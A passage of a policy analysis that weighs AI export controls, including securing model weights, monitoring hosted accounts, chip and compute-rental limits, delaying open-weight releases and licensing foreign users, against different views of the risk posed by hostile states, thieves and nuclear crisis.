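| Monitoring accounts on hosted models | Worth having against criminals | Essential | Helps against distillation | Little |
| Licences for all foreign users of a model | Not worth the cost | Weak against false identities | Does not protect weights | Almost none |
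| Delaying the release of dangerous open weights | Justified only by other users | Very useful if China takes part | Useful only if closed weights are secure too | Little |

Securing closed weights and monitoring hosted accounts do well on three of the four views, but neither is mainly an export control. A rule against exporting weights stops only lawful transfers, so it doesn't prevent theft. Export law can still help in limited ways, for example by making good security a condition of storing weights in a foreign data centre. Securing weights and monitoring accounts also protect against Chinese spies and ordinary criminals, so both would be worth doing even if Russia, Iran and North Korea turned out to be harmless.

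Blocking large chip purchases hinders training AI models much more than running them. But the controls are worth keeping even if revisionist states add little to frontier AI risk, because a lack of chips is part of the reason they add so little. Since the controls already exist, the practical question is how much more to spend on enforcing them. Stopping one shipment of a thousand servers would do more than trying to intercept gaming cards.

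A government worried about misuse might want to lower the limit on rented computing. To catch one copy of Kimi K3, it would have to cut the limit from 750 chips to about 40. Data centres would then have to investigate everyone who rented five servers, including many small companies. The state could respond by running a smaller model, so the number of investigations would rise quickly for a modest gain.

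Of the proposed controls, the case for delaying open-weight releases depends most on accepting one view of the danger. If the main danger is hostile states using downloaded models, a delay could do more than all the chip rules together, but only if Chinese companies also delayed their releases. If the main danger is theft, a delay could make matters worse by giving states more reason to steal. It would also deprive defenders of models that nobody can switch off, and some defenders wanted such models more after June 2026. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) recommends combining several layers of control because any single one will fail. This makes sense for measures that cover each other's gaps, but chip checks would not make up for a model that anyone can download.

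Requiring a license for every foreign user is a poor policy on all four views. The strongest case for it is an emergency in which a hosted model turns out to be extremely dangerous and nobody can fix its safeguards in time. But the government would then want to suspend access for Americans too, so a law letting it suspend any unsafe model, with published criteria and a right of appeal, would work better than export law.

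If the chief danger is nuclear crisis, almost none of these measures would help, because a crude automatic launch system needs no advanced chips or models. Some exports might even reduce the danger. After 2001 the United States reportedly spent almost $100 million helping Pakistan secure its nuclear weapons, with equipment such as helicopters, night-vision goggles and detectors. American officials also debated sharing the electronic locks that prevent unauthorised launches, but decided that the law did not allow it. Nobody is likely to offer North Korea such help soon, and Kim Jong Un might suspect that American locks would let the United States disable his weapons.
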